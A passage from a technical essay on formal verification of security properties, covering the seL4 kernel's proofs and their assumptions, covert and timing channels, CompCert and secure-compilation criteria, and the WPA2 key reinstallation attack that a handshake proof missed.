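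Even a correct formula restricts only the routes information can take. Rushby remarks that specifying what Crypto and Bypass must do is a separate problem, and a Bypass that copied the whole message into the header would satisfy the policy. A stricter specification would have to limit what a header may contain. An unencrypted address still reveals who is writing to whom, and the device's owners have to decide whether to accept that.

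## The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs run and which memory and devices they may use, so one error in it can expose everything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only a few basic mechanisms and leaves file systems, device drivers and similar services to ordinary programs. In July 2009, seL4 became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof about its actual code, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

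Programs on seL4 act through capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object, such as a thread, a page of memory or a message channel, together with certain rights over it. The kernel stores all capabilities, so a program can't forge one. At startup, an initial program with full authority divides the system into partitions, gives each partition its capabilities, and then destroys itself. The security theorems apply from that point on.

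### From machine code to confidentiality

The proofs form a chain. Functional correctness connects the C code to an abstract specification written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. For every starting state *s* and every sequence of events *e*,

outcomes of the C code from *s* under *e* ⊆ outcomes that the specification allows from *s* under *e*.

The C code refines the specification, so it can do nothing that the specification forbids. Binary correctness extends this guarantee to the machine code. Automatic tools check that the compiler's output matches the meaning that the proofs assign to the C code. Without this step, users have to trust GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and, as Heiser (2026) points out, may interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proofs.

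The security theorems are proved about the specification and extend to the code through refinement. Integrity means that a running program can change only what its capabilities allow. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) proves this for systems that create and delete objects, delegate authority and reconfigure their policy while they run.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), added confidentiality, in the form of intransitive noninterference, which the encryption device in the previous section also needed. Their version hides what a partition contains but not the fact that it ran, because partitions take turns on a fixed timetable that everyone may know. Write *s* ≈ₚ *t* if partition *p* can see no difference between states *s* and *t*. The team had to prove the following for every step the system can take:

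- Suppose that *s* ≈ₚ *t* and that the scheduler is in the same state in both.
- If the partition now running may send information to *p*, suppose also that it sees no difference between *s* and *t*.
- Then *s*′ ≈ₚ *t*′, where *s*′ and *t*′ are the states after the step.

What *p* sees next can therefore depend only on what *p* sees now, on the timetable, and on the running partition if the policy allows information to flow from that partition to *p*.

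Different links hold on different processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer announcements. Each entry applies only to certain boards and settings.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
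| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes, since 2021 | Announced but not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

*The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates the RISC-V integrity proof to July 2021 and the confidentiality proof to December 2021. The binary result for RISC-V appears in an announcement listed alongside RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V*. The multicore version of seL4 remains unverified.

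The chain of proofs is only as good as the abstract specification, but application programmers read the reference manual instead. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that nobody has yet proved that the specification satisfies what the manual's descriptions of the system calls imply. Sison's group at UNSW Sydney has nearly finished such proofs for a few calls.

### The 2013 threat model

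Murray and colleagues wrote down their threat model before stating the theorem, whereas the light bulb's was implicit. They assume that all user code running after initialisation is malicious and works together to break the information flow policy. The attacker knows how the system is configured and has all its source code, even the kernel's, but doesn't know what other partitions hold. The attacker can execute any sequence of instructions and attempt any kernel call, and aims to read or infer the contents of a partition that the policy keeps secret from them.

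None of this required knowledge of incentives. For example, if a car maker runs software from two suppliers on one chip, the threat model already assumes that the suppliers conspire, so nobody has to estimate whether they would.

The threat model is more generous to the defender about the surroundings. It assumes a physically secured machine with one processor core and trusted hardware, and it puts timing channels out of scope. Someone who wants to use the theorem has to judge whether attackers can get near the machine. A server in a locked room may qualify, but a drone that an enemy might capture does not, however well its software resists attacks by radio. (Heiser reports that in August 2021 a "steal this drone" challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON ended with all attacks defeated. That is evidence about the attacks people tried there, which the theorem can neither replace nor predict.)

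### What the assumptions take away from an attacker

The current list of assumptions is in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. Most of them are domain hypotheses, statements about code and hardware with no attacker in them. Yet each one removes something an attacker might do:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. An attacker therefore can't exploit a mistake in them, such as a register that the kernel fails to restore.
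- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it. An attacker can't swap a chip, lower the voltage, or change memory by any means other than writing to it.
- Caches and stored address translations have no effect on what the kernel does. An attacker can't use them to confuse or crash it.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel itself is running. The team proved a list of conditions that should ensure this, but the proof checker can't tell whether the list is complete. An attacker can't exploit a condition that is missing from it.
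- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct initial state. An attacker can't interfere with the start-up or benefit from an error in it.
- Only the processor and its memory management unit, which checks every address a program uses, access memory directly. An attacker can't make any other device write to memory.
- The machine model includes every channel through which information can leak. An attacker can't learn anything from, say, precise timing. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, and the Foundation writes that it knows it to be false.

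The assumption about devices conflicts with the threat model. Many network cards use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them store incoming packets in memory without involving the processor. On seL4, the card's driver is an ordinary user program that sets the address where the card stores packets. A malicious driver can supply an address inside the kernel, and an accomplice can then send a packet over the network to overwrite part of the kernel with chosen data. The memory management unit doesn't prevent this because it checks the processor's memory accesses, not the card's.

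All user code is assumed to be malicious, but a system with a DMA card is safe only if the card's driver is not malicious. The seL4 Foundation's answer is to leave out DMA devices or verify their drivers too. Some machines have an IOMMU, which restricts the addresses a device can reach. In 2013 Murray and colleagues hoped it would allow them to relax the assumption about DMA, but no verified configuration takes the IOMMU into account so far. Recognising the problem requires knowledge of the system's interfaces, because the list of kernel calls doesn't show that an outsider can act on the system through the card.

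Experience suggests that these assumptions are where problems occur. According to the Foundation's own account in *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of code outside the proofs, even in verified configurations.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one such defect. On 32-bit Arm, a program could map a page of memory, remove the table that made the page reachable, and then ask the kernel to clean the page's data out of the cache. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, so it tried to use an invalid address and crashed the system. Every earlier version had this flaw, including the verified ones, whose proof assumes that cache maintenance works. An attacker needs capabilities that the two standard frameworks for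 building seL4 systems don't grant, but the Foundation still rated the flaw critical. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers audited code that the proofs don't cover, and the Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several problems.

### Leaks that turned up during the proof

Murray and colleagues hoped that earlier proofs had already removed any flaw serious enough to require changes to the kernel's code, and this turned out to be true. They added a scheduler for partitions and made one small change to simplify the verification. But they found several ways partitions could signal to each other using ordinary kernel features.

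One involved deleting objects. seL4 destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it. Suppose that a partition called Vault holds an encryption key and a partition called Web is connected to the internet. The policy allows information to flow from Web to Vault but not back, and each holds a capability to an object *X*. If both run malicious code, they can do the following:

1. To send a 1, Vault deletes its capability to *X*. To send a 0, Vault keeps it.
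2. Web then deletes its own capability to *X*.
3. If Vault sent a 1, Web's capability was the last, and the kernel destroys *X*. If Vault sent a 0, *X* survives.
4. Web finds out which of the two happened, for instance by testing whether the memory that *X* occupied is free again.

Each object carries one bit, so 128 shared objects could transmit a 128-bit key. Every operation is legitimate. Vault never writes to anything that belongs to Web, and each gives up only its own capabilities.

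The proof exposes this even if no one has considered that Vault and Web might collude. Web can't distinguish a state *s* in which Vault still has its capability from a state *t* in which Vault doesn't. After Web deletes its own capability, it can distinguish them, so the step violates the requirement above. Anyone trying to prove the requirement for the delete operation gets stuck on whether another capability exists, because Web isn't allowed to know that.

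The team closed the channel by placing a copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a container that no partition can reach. Web's capability to *X* is then never the last one, so *X* survives whatever Vault does. As a result, channels between partitions can't be destroyed while the system runs. The integrity theorem is less restrictive, which shows that keeping secrets can require restrictions that preventing unauthorised changes does not.

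Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, caused another leak because seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. A partition might, for example, get its device to raise an interrupt during another partition's turn. The team therefore assumed that every interrupt except the timer's is switched off, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for new events.

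The remaining leaks came from hidden kernel state. In some places the specification left a choice unspecified, the C code made it using internal data, and user programs could see the result, much as the memory allocator in the previous section picked an even or odd page depending on a secret bit. The team's version of noninterference rules out any unspecified choice that users can see, so each such case blocked the proof. The team rewrote the specification to describe how the kernel makes these choices, then repaired the proofs that depended on it. Some choices, such as how the kernel numbers address spaces internally, are still unspecified, but users never see them.

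Murray and colleagues report that some channels were "initially surprising even to those who had worked with seL4 for years". These people knew how deletion worked, but nobody had explicitly considered that it might carry a signal. They had expected other leaks, such as information flowing back to the sender when the sender has to wait for the receiver. Knowing the interface was enough to find both kinds of leak, but only because the proof covered every operation, including those that seemed harmless.

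A prover without models of people would have got stuck at the same steps, but it could not have chosen the remedies so easily. The team restricted how people may configure seL4 instead of rewriting the interrupt code, partly based on a judgement about what users need. Builders of similar systems already poll their devices, so they would hardly notice the restriction.

### Leaks that the proof could not reveal

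The machine model has no detailed clock, so the proof gives little assurance about timing. One timing channel comes from the scheduler. The kernel postpones a partition switch until it finishes the current system call or reaches a point where it can pause. A partition that makes a call just before its turn ends therefore delays the next partition, which may detect the delay.

Suppose the sender gets 50 turns per second and the receiver can reliably tell a late start from a punctual one. The channel then carries 50 bits per second, so a 128-bit key leaks in less than three seconds, while a gigabyte of video takes about five years. A leak at this rate is fatal for a key but nearly irrelevant for a film. Forbidding system calls near the end of a turn would close the channel but slow the system down. Murray and colleagues leave that choice to whoever deploys the kernel, since it depends on the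 setting and what is at stake there.

The proof also can't detect a leak through hardware that the model leaves out. In 2013 Murray and colleagues described a hypothetical port of seL4 to a processor with extra registers, which the kernel fails to clear when it switches partitions. One partition could then leave a message in those registers for the next, and the theorem would still hold because the model doesn't include them.

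The July 2026 release fixed a very similar flaw in how seL4 handles the Arm register PAR_EL1 when it runs guest operating systems. If one guest wrote to the register at the right moment, another could later read back that value instead of its own. The flaw had existed on 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0, and it affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that the kernel switches contexts correctly. The seL4 Foundation rated its severity medium and classed it as a breach of integrity, although a value that passes from one guest to another could in principle also carry a message.

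Rowhammer violates a more basic part of the hardware assumption. Under the threat model, the attacker can execute any instructions, including the rapid memory accesses that flip bits in neighbouring rows. If a flipped bit is in a table that determines which memory a partition can reach, the partition might gain access to another partition's data without making a forbidden kernel call.

In its security policy, the seL4 Foundation invites reports of hardware that breaks the proofs' assumptions but warns that some of these assumptions may be impossible to fix. Its example is the assumption that memory cannot be corrupted, which it calls "quite fundamental to the proofs".

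Berger and Naseredini (2026) note in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* that no formal framework had connected Rowhammer faults with the behaviour of programs. They begin to develop one by defining a probabilistic model in which accesses to some rows can flip bits in others. A kernel proof based on such a model would probably have to bound the chance of a breach, since it could no longer rule one out. It would also need realistic figures for how easily a particular chip's bits flip, and those have to come from physical measurements.

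### Time protection

Caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data, create a timing channel that needs no kernel calls. Suppose a spy program fills the cache with its own data, and then another program, the Trojan, runs. The Trojan sends a 1 by reading enough of its own memory to push the spy's data out of the cache, or a 0 by doing nothing. On its next turn, the spy times its reads of its own data, and slow reads mean 1. Spectre uses such a channel to transmit the data it steals.

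Researchers around seL4 have developed a defence called time protection, which has three parts:

- Partition. The kernel divides the larger caches, which sit outside the processor core, between programs. It does this by choosing which addresses each program gets, because a physical address determines where in the cache its data can go.
- Flush. The caches and prediction tables inside the core can't be divided in this way, so the kernel resets them to a fixed state whenever it switches between partitions.
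- Pad. Flushing takes longer when the previous program has changed more, which would itself be a signal. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed moment before it starts the next program. If the switch can take anywhere from 5 to 40 microseconds, for example, it might always wait for 50.

Qian Ge and colleagues built time protection into seL4 and measured it on x86 and Arm processors, publishing the work in 2018 and 2019. According to Sison's summary, it was measurably effective as far as the hardware supported it, but the processors had no instruction to flush many of the components inside the core. Some of these components couldn't be switched off either, so some channels were impossible to close. An experimental RISC-V processor now provides the missing support, including an instruction, fence.t, that flushes everything inside the core and then waits until a set time.

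To prove that time protection works, the researchers require that anything inside the processor that could affect one program's speed is either out of other programs' reach or reset to a fixed state before the switch. They therefore didn't have to predict how long each memory access takes. For padding, Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, describes a model in which the clock is a counter that never runs backwards and allows only two operations, adding a constant and comparing two values. The proof must show that the kernel stops waiting as soon as the counter reaches the start time plus the longest time the switch can take. This makes timing a matter of ordinary functional correctness, provided that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

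By October 2022 the team had specified the isolation property and proved it for a high-level model, though not yet for seL4 itself. Sison and colleagues published the formalisation in 2023. It allows more precise policies than the earlier seL4 proofs, in which a partition that could receive any information from another could learn about all of that partition. A policy can now let information flow between two partitions through a particular piece of memory while preventing them from learning about each other's cache use.

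This precision matters for one-way communication. Suppose Web can write to a buffer that Vault can only read. Vault's reads still change the cache's contents, so Web can time its own accesses to the buffer and discover whether Vault has read it. Information therefore flows backwards through a channel that looks strictly one-way. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports Varun Sethu's experiments with several remedies. When the kernel copied data between two separate buffers, the correlation between the reads of the Trojan (Vault's role) and the timings of the spy (Web's role) disappeared, but copying added roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. Clearing the shared part of the cache by filling it with other data was unreliable because large buffers still leaked.

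Verifying that last method would also require knowing exactly how the cache chooses what to discard. Manufacturers don't normally reveal this, for commercial reasons, and it can't be deduced from the published interface. Sison considers a dedicated flush instruction a more reasonable request.

At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Sison presented time protection as unfinished work. The original plan was to record every address that the kernel touches as it runs. Many existing proofs relied on nothing changing, but the record changed in more than 125 places, and more than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired some. The team has since switched to proving that references between kernel objects never point outside a fixed set of permitted addresses. They are still proving this for the abstract specification and working to carry the proof down to the C code. They are also adding padding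 to the cache flushes that one-way communication needs on the new hardware, and will verify that communication next. There is not yet a theorem that seL4's code prevents timing leaks.

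## The CompCert compiler and hostile linked code

For seL4, automatic tools check the machine code that an ordinary compiler produces. Verifying the compiler itself makes it unnecessary to check each program's machine code separately. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that Leroy and his colleagues verified in Coq. At the time, it produced code for PowerPC processors, which the team chose because they are popular in avionics.

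Write *S*↓ for the result of compiling a program *S*. The main theorem is as follows:

If no run of *S* goes wrong, then every observable behaviour of *S*↓ is also an observable behaviour of *S*.

A program's observable behaviour is whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, and the list of its input and output operations. A program goes wrong when it runs into undefined behaviour, for example by writing past the end of an array. The theorem holds in only one direction because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression. CompCert may also refuse to compile a program. Leroy remarks that a compiler that refused every program would count as verified, although it would be useless.

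The compiled program meets any specification of observable behaviour that engineers have proved for its source. This includes noninterference between inputs and outputs, even though refinement can break hyperproperties in general. The proof starts from Clight, a simplified, deterministic form of C, so a program that never goes wrong has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, and the compiled program has the same one. The theorem does not cover timing, because running time is not part of the observable behaviour.

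### Where testers found the bugs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested such guarantees with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting programs and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

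CompCert also had bugs. One version got the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*) wrong. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1 ("true"), but the compiled function returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares C code for the verified passes. Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC. The description omitted the 16-bit limit on a certain offset, so CompCert generated an instruction with the offset −44432, which the assembler rejected.

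Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined where errors could still get in, including the models of the source and target languages and the way CompCert calls external algorithms.

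All this is strong evidence for the theorem but almost no evidence about security, because attackers look for inputs that trigger undefined behaviour, which Csmith is designed to avoid. The C99 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and Csmith is meant to avoid all of them because a program with undefined behaviour has no correct output to compare.

### An overflow and a hostile neighbour

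Consider a door controller with this code:

```
char buf[64]
int admin = 0
read a packet of n bytes into buf
if admin = 1 then open the door
```

In CompCert's model, memory consists of separate blocks, and a pointer is a block plus an offset. No offset from `buf` leads to `admin`, so the program goes wrong when a packet is longer than 64 bytes. On a real chip, `admin` may come right after `buf`. If it does, an attacker can open the door by sending 68 bytes, the last four of which encode the number 1.

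The theorem does not apply, because the source can go wrong. *SECOMP* (Thibault, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer version, in which the compiled program must follow the source up to the overflow but may then do anything, and the attacker chooses what it does. According to the paper, Microsoft and Chrome both attribute around 70% of their high-severity security bugs to memory errors of this general kind.

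Compilers can also make matters worse by assuming that undefined behaviour never happens. Yang and colleagues describe a case in Google's Native Client, software for confining untrusted programs. After a routine rewrite, the code shifted the number 1 left by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers, which is undefined. The compiler therefore turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

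*Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) adds stack canaries to a version of CompCert and proves the new passes sound. A canary is a value that a function places on the stack and checks before it returns, because an overflow would probably have changed it. Leroy's theorem covers programs that never go wrong, and in those programs the canary never changes, so the theorem would hold even if the check never stopped an attack.

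The second attack needs no bug in the verified component. Suppose that a component keeps a PIN, which the owner enters at start-up, and lets other code test guesses:

```
static int pin;
int check(int guess) { return guess == pin; }
```

The word `static` hides the variable's name from other files, so C code that avoids undefined behaviour can only find the PIN by guessing it through calls to `check`, which may take thousands of tries. But hostile assembly code linked with the component can load the PIN from memory with one instruction. CompCert's theorem doesn't cover this attack, because it compares a whole C program with its compiled version, and the hostile code wasn't compiled from C. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) gives a more realistic example. A cryptographic library may provably never reveal a server's private key through its functions, but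 once it is linked into a large web server written in C, an attacker who exploits a buffer overflow elsewhere in the server can read the key from memory.

Since version 2.7, CompCert's proof has also covered files that a programmer compiles separately and then links. The proof assumes that all the files went through the compiler, so it does not offer protection against hostile code. Abate and colleagues discuss more permissive theorems that cover any linked code that behaves like some piece of source code. Careful hand-written assembly would qualify, but the code that reads the PIN would not, because no well-defined C code can do the same.

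### The erasure that a compiler may delete

Programmers who worry about leftover secrets often overwrite them after use:

```
read the password into pw
ok := (pw is correct)
set every byte of pw to 0
return ok
```

Nothing reads `pw` after the third line erases it, so an optimising compiler may delete that line. The password then stays in memory until something else overwrites it, and hostile code in the same program may find it first. CompCert's theorem permits the deletion because the contents of memory are not an observable behaviour, and the program's input and output are the same with or without the erasure.

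The programmer can make the theorem cover the erasure by keeping the password in a global variable marked `volatile`, a C keyword for memory that something outside the program may read or change. CompCert's traces record writes to such variables, so the compiler has to keep the writes that zero the password. The compiler may still leave copies of the password in registers or elsewhere in memory, which the traces don't cover.

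### Attackers as a quantifier

Secure compilation aims to ensure that an attacker who writes machine code can do no more to a program than one who writes in the source language. Its theorems model the attacker as the program's context, which is the code around the program.

The classic criterion for secure compilation is full abstraction, which Abadi proposed in *Protection in Programming-Language Translations* (1998). Two programs are equivalent if no context can tell them apart. The part of full abstraction that matters for security requires the compiler to turn equivalent programs into equivalent programs. For example, suppose two components differ only in whether they store the number 1 or 2, and neither ever reveals or uses its number. No C context can distinguish them without undefined behaviour. Hostile assembly code can distinguish them by reading memory, so an ordinary compiler is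 not fully abstract.

However, full abstraction only preserves equivalences between programs, so a compiler can satisfy it while adding dangerous behaviour to every program. Abate and colleagues construct such a compiler from a language of booleans to a language of numbers. It translates true to 0 and false to 1. If a compiled function receives 2, it runs forever, and if it receives 3 or more, it outputs 42. A source function that always outputs 0 can therefore output 42 after compilation if hostile code calls it with 3. The compiler is still correct, because compiled source code only passes 0 or 1, and it preserves equivalence, because it adds the same behaviour to every function of the same type.

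Abate and colleagues therefore define a family of criteria that directly preserve the properties people want. The simplest, robust safety preservation, concerns safety properties, which a single finite run can violate. Write *A*[*P*] for program *P* linked with context *A*. The criterion is as follows:

For every safety property π and every source program *P*,
if *A*[*P*] satisfies π for every source context *A*,
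then *B*[*P*↓] satisfies π for every target context *B*.

The phrase "every target context *B*" in the last line represents the attacker. *B* may be a malicious library, a compromised legacy program, or random bytes that happen to be valid instructions, and its author's motives and skill make no difference.

An equivalent form is more convenient for proofs. It requires that whenever *B*[*P*↓] can produce a finite trace *m*, there is some source context *A* for which *A*[*P*] also produces *m*. In other words, every attack in machine code must have a corresponding attack in the source language with the same result.

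Suppose the PIN component also controls a door. It logs each guess and opens the door only if the guess is right. The safety property is that the door opens only if the last logged guess was the PIN. If the compiler preserves this property robustly, hostile code cannot jump straight to the instruction that opens the door, but it may still read the PIN and submit it as a guess. The resulting trace shows one correct guess and an open door, and a source attacker could have produced the same trace by luck.

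Excluding this requires the preservation of hypersafety, which covers requirements such as noninterference. The source attacker must then explain several runs at once. If hostile code guesses 4831 when the PIN is 4831, and 2999 when the PIN is 2999, no single lucky attacker can account for both. A compiler that meets this criterion has to hide the program's data, including any passwords left over in memory. Criteria that compare different programs demand even more:

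| What the compiler preserves | What one source attacker must reproduce | What the attacker must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | One finite run | Tamper with the program's data and control flow |
| Hypersafety | Any finite set of finite runs | Also read its private data |
| All relations between programs | All runs of all programs | Also learn about its code |

Hiding code adds substantial overhead, since a compiler may have to pad every program to a fixed size and clear registers that reveal where code lies in memory. Abate and colleagues note that side channels can make this effort pointless, for instance if the context can measure time from another thread. They recommend choosing a criterion for each application, which means deciding what its owners need to protect.

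The strength of the attacker depends on both the criterion and which contexts count. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves the strongest criterion in the family for programs written in F\*, a language for verified software. But its target contexts are well-typed programs, so the proof does not cover an attacker who writes raw assembly. A weaker criterion that covers arbitrary machine code may be more useful to someone who expects to link with such code.

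### SECOMP and compromised compartments

SECOMP extends CompCert with compartments. The programmer assigns every function and global variable to a compartment. Each compartment has an interface that lists the functions it offers, the functions it may call in other compartments, and the system calls it may use. Compartments share no memory and can pass each other only plain values such as numbers, not pointers.

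In the door controller, a Parser compartment might read packets, a Pin compartment might check guesses, and a Door compartment might operate the lock. Parser may call `check` in Pin, and only Pin may call `open` in Door. Suppose Parser has the buffer overflow and receives a 100-byte packet. Ordinary CompCert guarantees nothing about any part of the program from that point on. With SECOMP, Parser can then act as arbitrary code but must still respect its interface, so it can submit guesses but cannot call `open`.

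The theorem treats each compartment as trustworthy until it first goes wrong and as part of the attacker from then on, so nobody has to predict which one will fail. If Parser sends a guess that makes Pin go wrong, Pin becomes part of the attacker too, and the guarantee then covers only Door. The attacker could then open the door, because Door's interface lets Pin open it.

The proof that a given attack has a counterpart in C takes five steps:

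1. From the trace of the attack, construct a complete C program that produces the same trace without undefined behaviour. Roughly, each function counts the events so far and carries out the next one on a fixed script.
2. Compile this program. By compiler correctness, the compiled version also produces the trace.
3. Combine the compromised compartments of the scripted program with the uncompromised compartments of the original. Show that the mixture still produces the trace. This step is known as recomposition.
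4. Use compiler correctness in the other direction to get back to C. The original source, linked with the scripted attacker, either produces the whole trace or goes wrong on the way.
5. If it goes wrong, show that one of the uncompromised compartments is to blame, since the script contains no undefined behaviour. That compartment then joins the attacker.

Recomposition exposed an attack that the team had missed. When a function call has more arguments than fit into registers, the rest go on the stack. If Parser passes such arguments to Pin, and Pin calls Parser back before finishing, Parser could use the callback to change those arguments, perhaps after Pin has checked them. The team noticed this because they could not complete the proof, and they changed the assembly language's rules to make old arguments read-only. The deletion channel in seL4 was also found through a failed proof step,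 before anyone had thought of it as an attack.

SECOMP adds about 43,000 lines to CompCert, most of them for proofs. By 2024 the team had proved every step in Coq, but had not yet joined the steps into a single machine-checked theorem. They also assumed that CompCert never refuses to compile the scripted programs, and tested this on more than 100,000 random cases. The theorem covers only safety, although Thibault and colleagues expect that they can extend the approach to confidentiality. They had tried SECOMP only on very simple code, mainly because real compartments usually need to exchange more than single numbers. Thibault's thesis (2025) describes how to prove a much stronger criterion and handle shared memory, which SECOMP doesn't yet support.

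A more serious limitation is that the proof ends at a version of RISC-V assembly in which compartments are already isolated. If code in Parser tries to load Pin's data, the load fails because the team defined the language that way. The language also keeps a protected record of calls, so that a compartment can only return to the right place. An ordinary RISC-V chip does neither, so Parser could read the PIN. The theorem therefore specifies what a protection mechanism has to do, and users need a separate argument that their hardware or software does it.

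The team built but did not verify a prototype for CHERI, a processor design in which a program can reach memory only through unforgeable pointers with fixed bounds. Their proof technique doesn't extend easily to that level because code there is stored in memory as ordinary bytes. One compartment can read another's code and act on what it finds, so recomposition may fail when the proof exchanges compartments. *Blame aware Recomposition for Formally Secure Low level Compiler Backends* (2026) proposes a change to the technique that makes it possible to verify a more concrete protection mechanism.

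The full paper on this work, *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* (2026), also reports that the researchers had Claude Opus prove auxiliary lemmas about machine arithmetic and mirror-image versions of some cases. A prover would not need a model of people for these tasks.

### The knowledge behind "every target context"

Moving from correct to secure compilation required knowing two things about interfaces. First, a linker accepts code from anywhere, so other code can reach a component without going through its list of functions. Second, a description of the target machine had to include what such code can do, such as jump into the middle of a function or change old arguments. Anything that description leaves out requires physical knowledge. Thibault and colleagues leave attacks like Spectre to future work, and the proofs that some compilers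 preserve constant-time code address a different attacker, who only observes.

A prover without models of people could work with the quantifier over contexts as easily as with any other. It could even have found the stack attack, because the attack appeared as a gap in a proof. But it could not have decided that Parser should be unable to open the door, because that depends on what the owner wants. It also could not have chosen between the criteria without knowing whether the PIN must stay secret or the door only has to stay shut.

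Whether a program needs any of this depends on who supplies the rest of its code. An aircraft manufacturer that controls every file in a flight computer may reasonably rely on Leroy's theorem if it has also ruled out undefined behaviour. A browser that runs code from any website cannot rely on it. A prover could not determine from the text of either program who supplies the rest of the code.

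## The Wi-Fi handshake and TLS 1.3

Researchers who analyse network protocols treat the network as hostile, much as secure compilation treats the code around a program. They use an attacker model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed in the early 1980s. The Dolev–Yao attacker receives every message and may read it, drop it, delay it, resend it later, or build new messages from parts of old ones, but cannot break the cryptography. Without the key, the attacker can store an encrypted message or pass it on, but cannot read or change its contents.

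Suppose a garage-door opener accepts the word "open", encrypted with a key it shares with the owner. An attacker can't read or produce this message, but can record it on Monday and send it again on Tuesday, when the owner is away. Designers usually prevent this with a nonce, a number used only once. The opener sends a new random nonce each time, and the owner has to encrypt it along with the command, so the opener rejects Monday's message on Tuesday.

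The model leaves out the attacker's motives, and Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of protocols, allows the attacker any sequence of actions, however pointless. Incentives enter only through the rule that the attacker can't break cryptography. Yatapanage and Jones list the usual assumptions behind protocols, and one is that brute-force attacks are not economic. This is true of a random 128-bit key whatever the attacker's budget, so nobody has to estimate that budget, but it may be false for a password that somebody made up.

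### The handshake that researchers had proved secure

WPA2 is a widely used security protocol for Wi-Fi. It starts each connection with a four-way handshake between a client, such as a phone, and an access point, such as a home router. Both already hold a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. The handshake produces a new session key:

1. The access point sends a fresh nonce.
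2. The client chooses its own nonce, computes the session key from the shared secret and the two nonces, and sends its nonce.
3. The access point computes the same session key. It then sends the client a group key for broadcast traffic, encrypted with the session key.
4. The client installs both keys, which means that it starts using them to encrypt and decrypt traffic, and sends a confirmation. The access point then installs the session key too.

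Messages 2 to 4 also carry a code that only someone with the session key can compute, so an attacker can't forge them.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for this handshake and the protocols around it. According to the paper, the proof holds for a variety of failure-recovery strategies. For more than a decade, nobody published an attack on the handshake other than guessing the password.

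### Installing the same key twice

After installing the session key *k*, a device numbers its packets and uses a different keystream for each one. A keystream is a string of bits computed from the key and the packet number *n*. The device encrypts a packet *m* as

*c* = *m* ⊕ *S*(*k*, *n*),

where *S*(*k*, *n*) is the keystream and ⊕ flips each bit of *m* where the keystream has a 1. If two packets use the same key and number, the keystream cancels out:

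*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

Suppose the packets 0110 and 0011 are both encrypted with the keystream 1100. The attacker sees 1010 and 1111, whose XOR is 0101. If the attacker knows that the first packet was 0110, XORing it with 0101 gives the second packet, 0011. Many packets have predictable contents, so this is a realistic way to read Wi-Fi traffic.

In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, described how to make devices reuse packet numbers. The attacker stands between the client and the access point and proceeds as follows:

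1. The attacker forwards messages 1 to 3. The client installs the session key, sets its packet counter to 0 and sends message 4.
2. The attacker blocks message 4. Meanwhile, the client starts sending encrypted data.
3. The access point concludes that message 3 got lost and sends it again, as the standard prescribes. The attacker forwards it.
4. The client installs the same key again and resets the counter to 0. Its next packets reuse the earlier keystream.

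Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable. A remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggests erasing the key from memory after installing it, which is normally good practice. When these devices received message 3 again, they installed the erased key, which was now all zeros, so anyone could decrypt their traffic.

The 2005 proof showed that the session key stays secret and that each party is talking to the other. Both statements remain true under this attack, because the attacker never learns the session key and never forges a handshake message. Vanhoef (2017) noted in his slides on the attack that the encryption had also been proved secure. But that kind of proof assumes that packet numbers never repeat under one key, and the handshake proof did not guarantee this. It left out key installation, which resets a counter inside the cipher. Erbsen's advice to prove both sides of every interface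 applies here.

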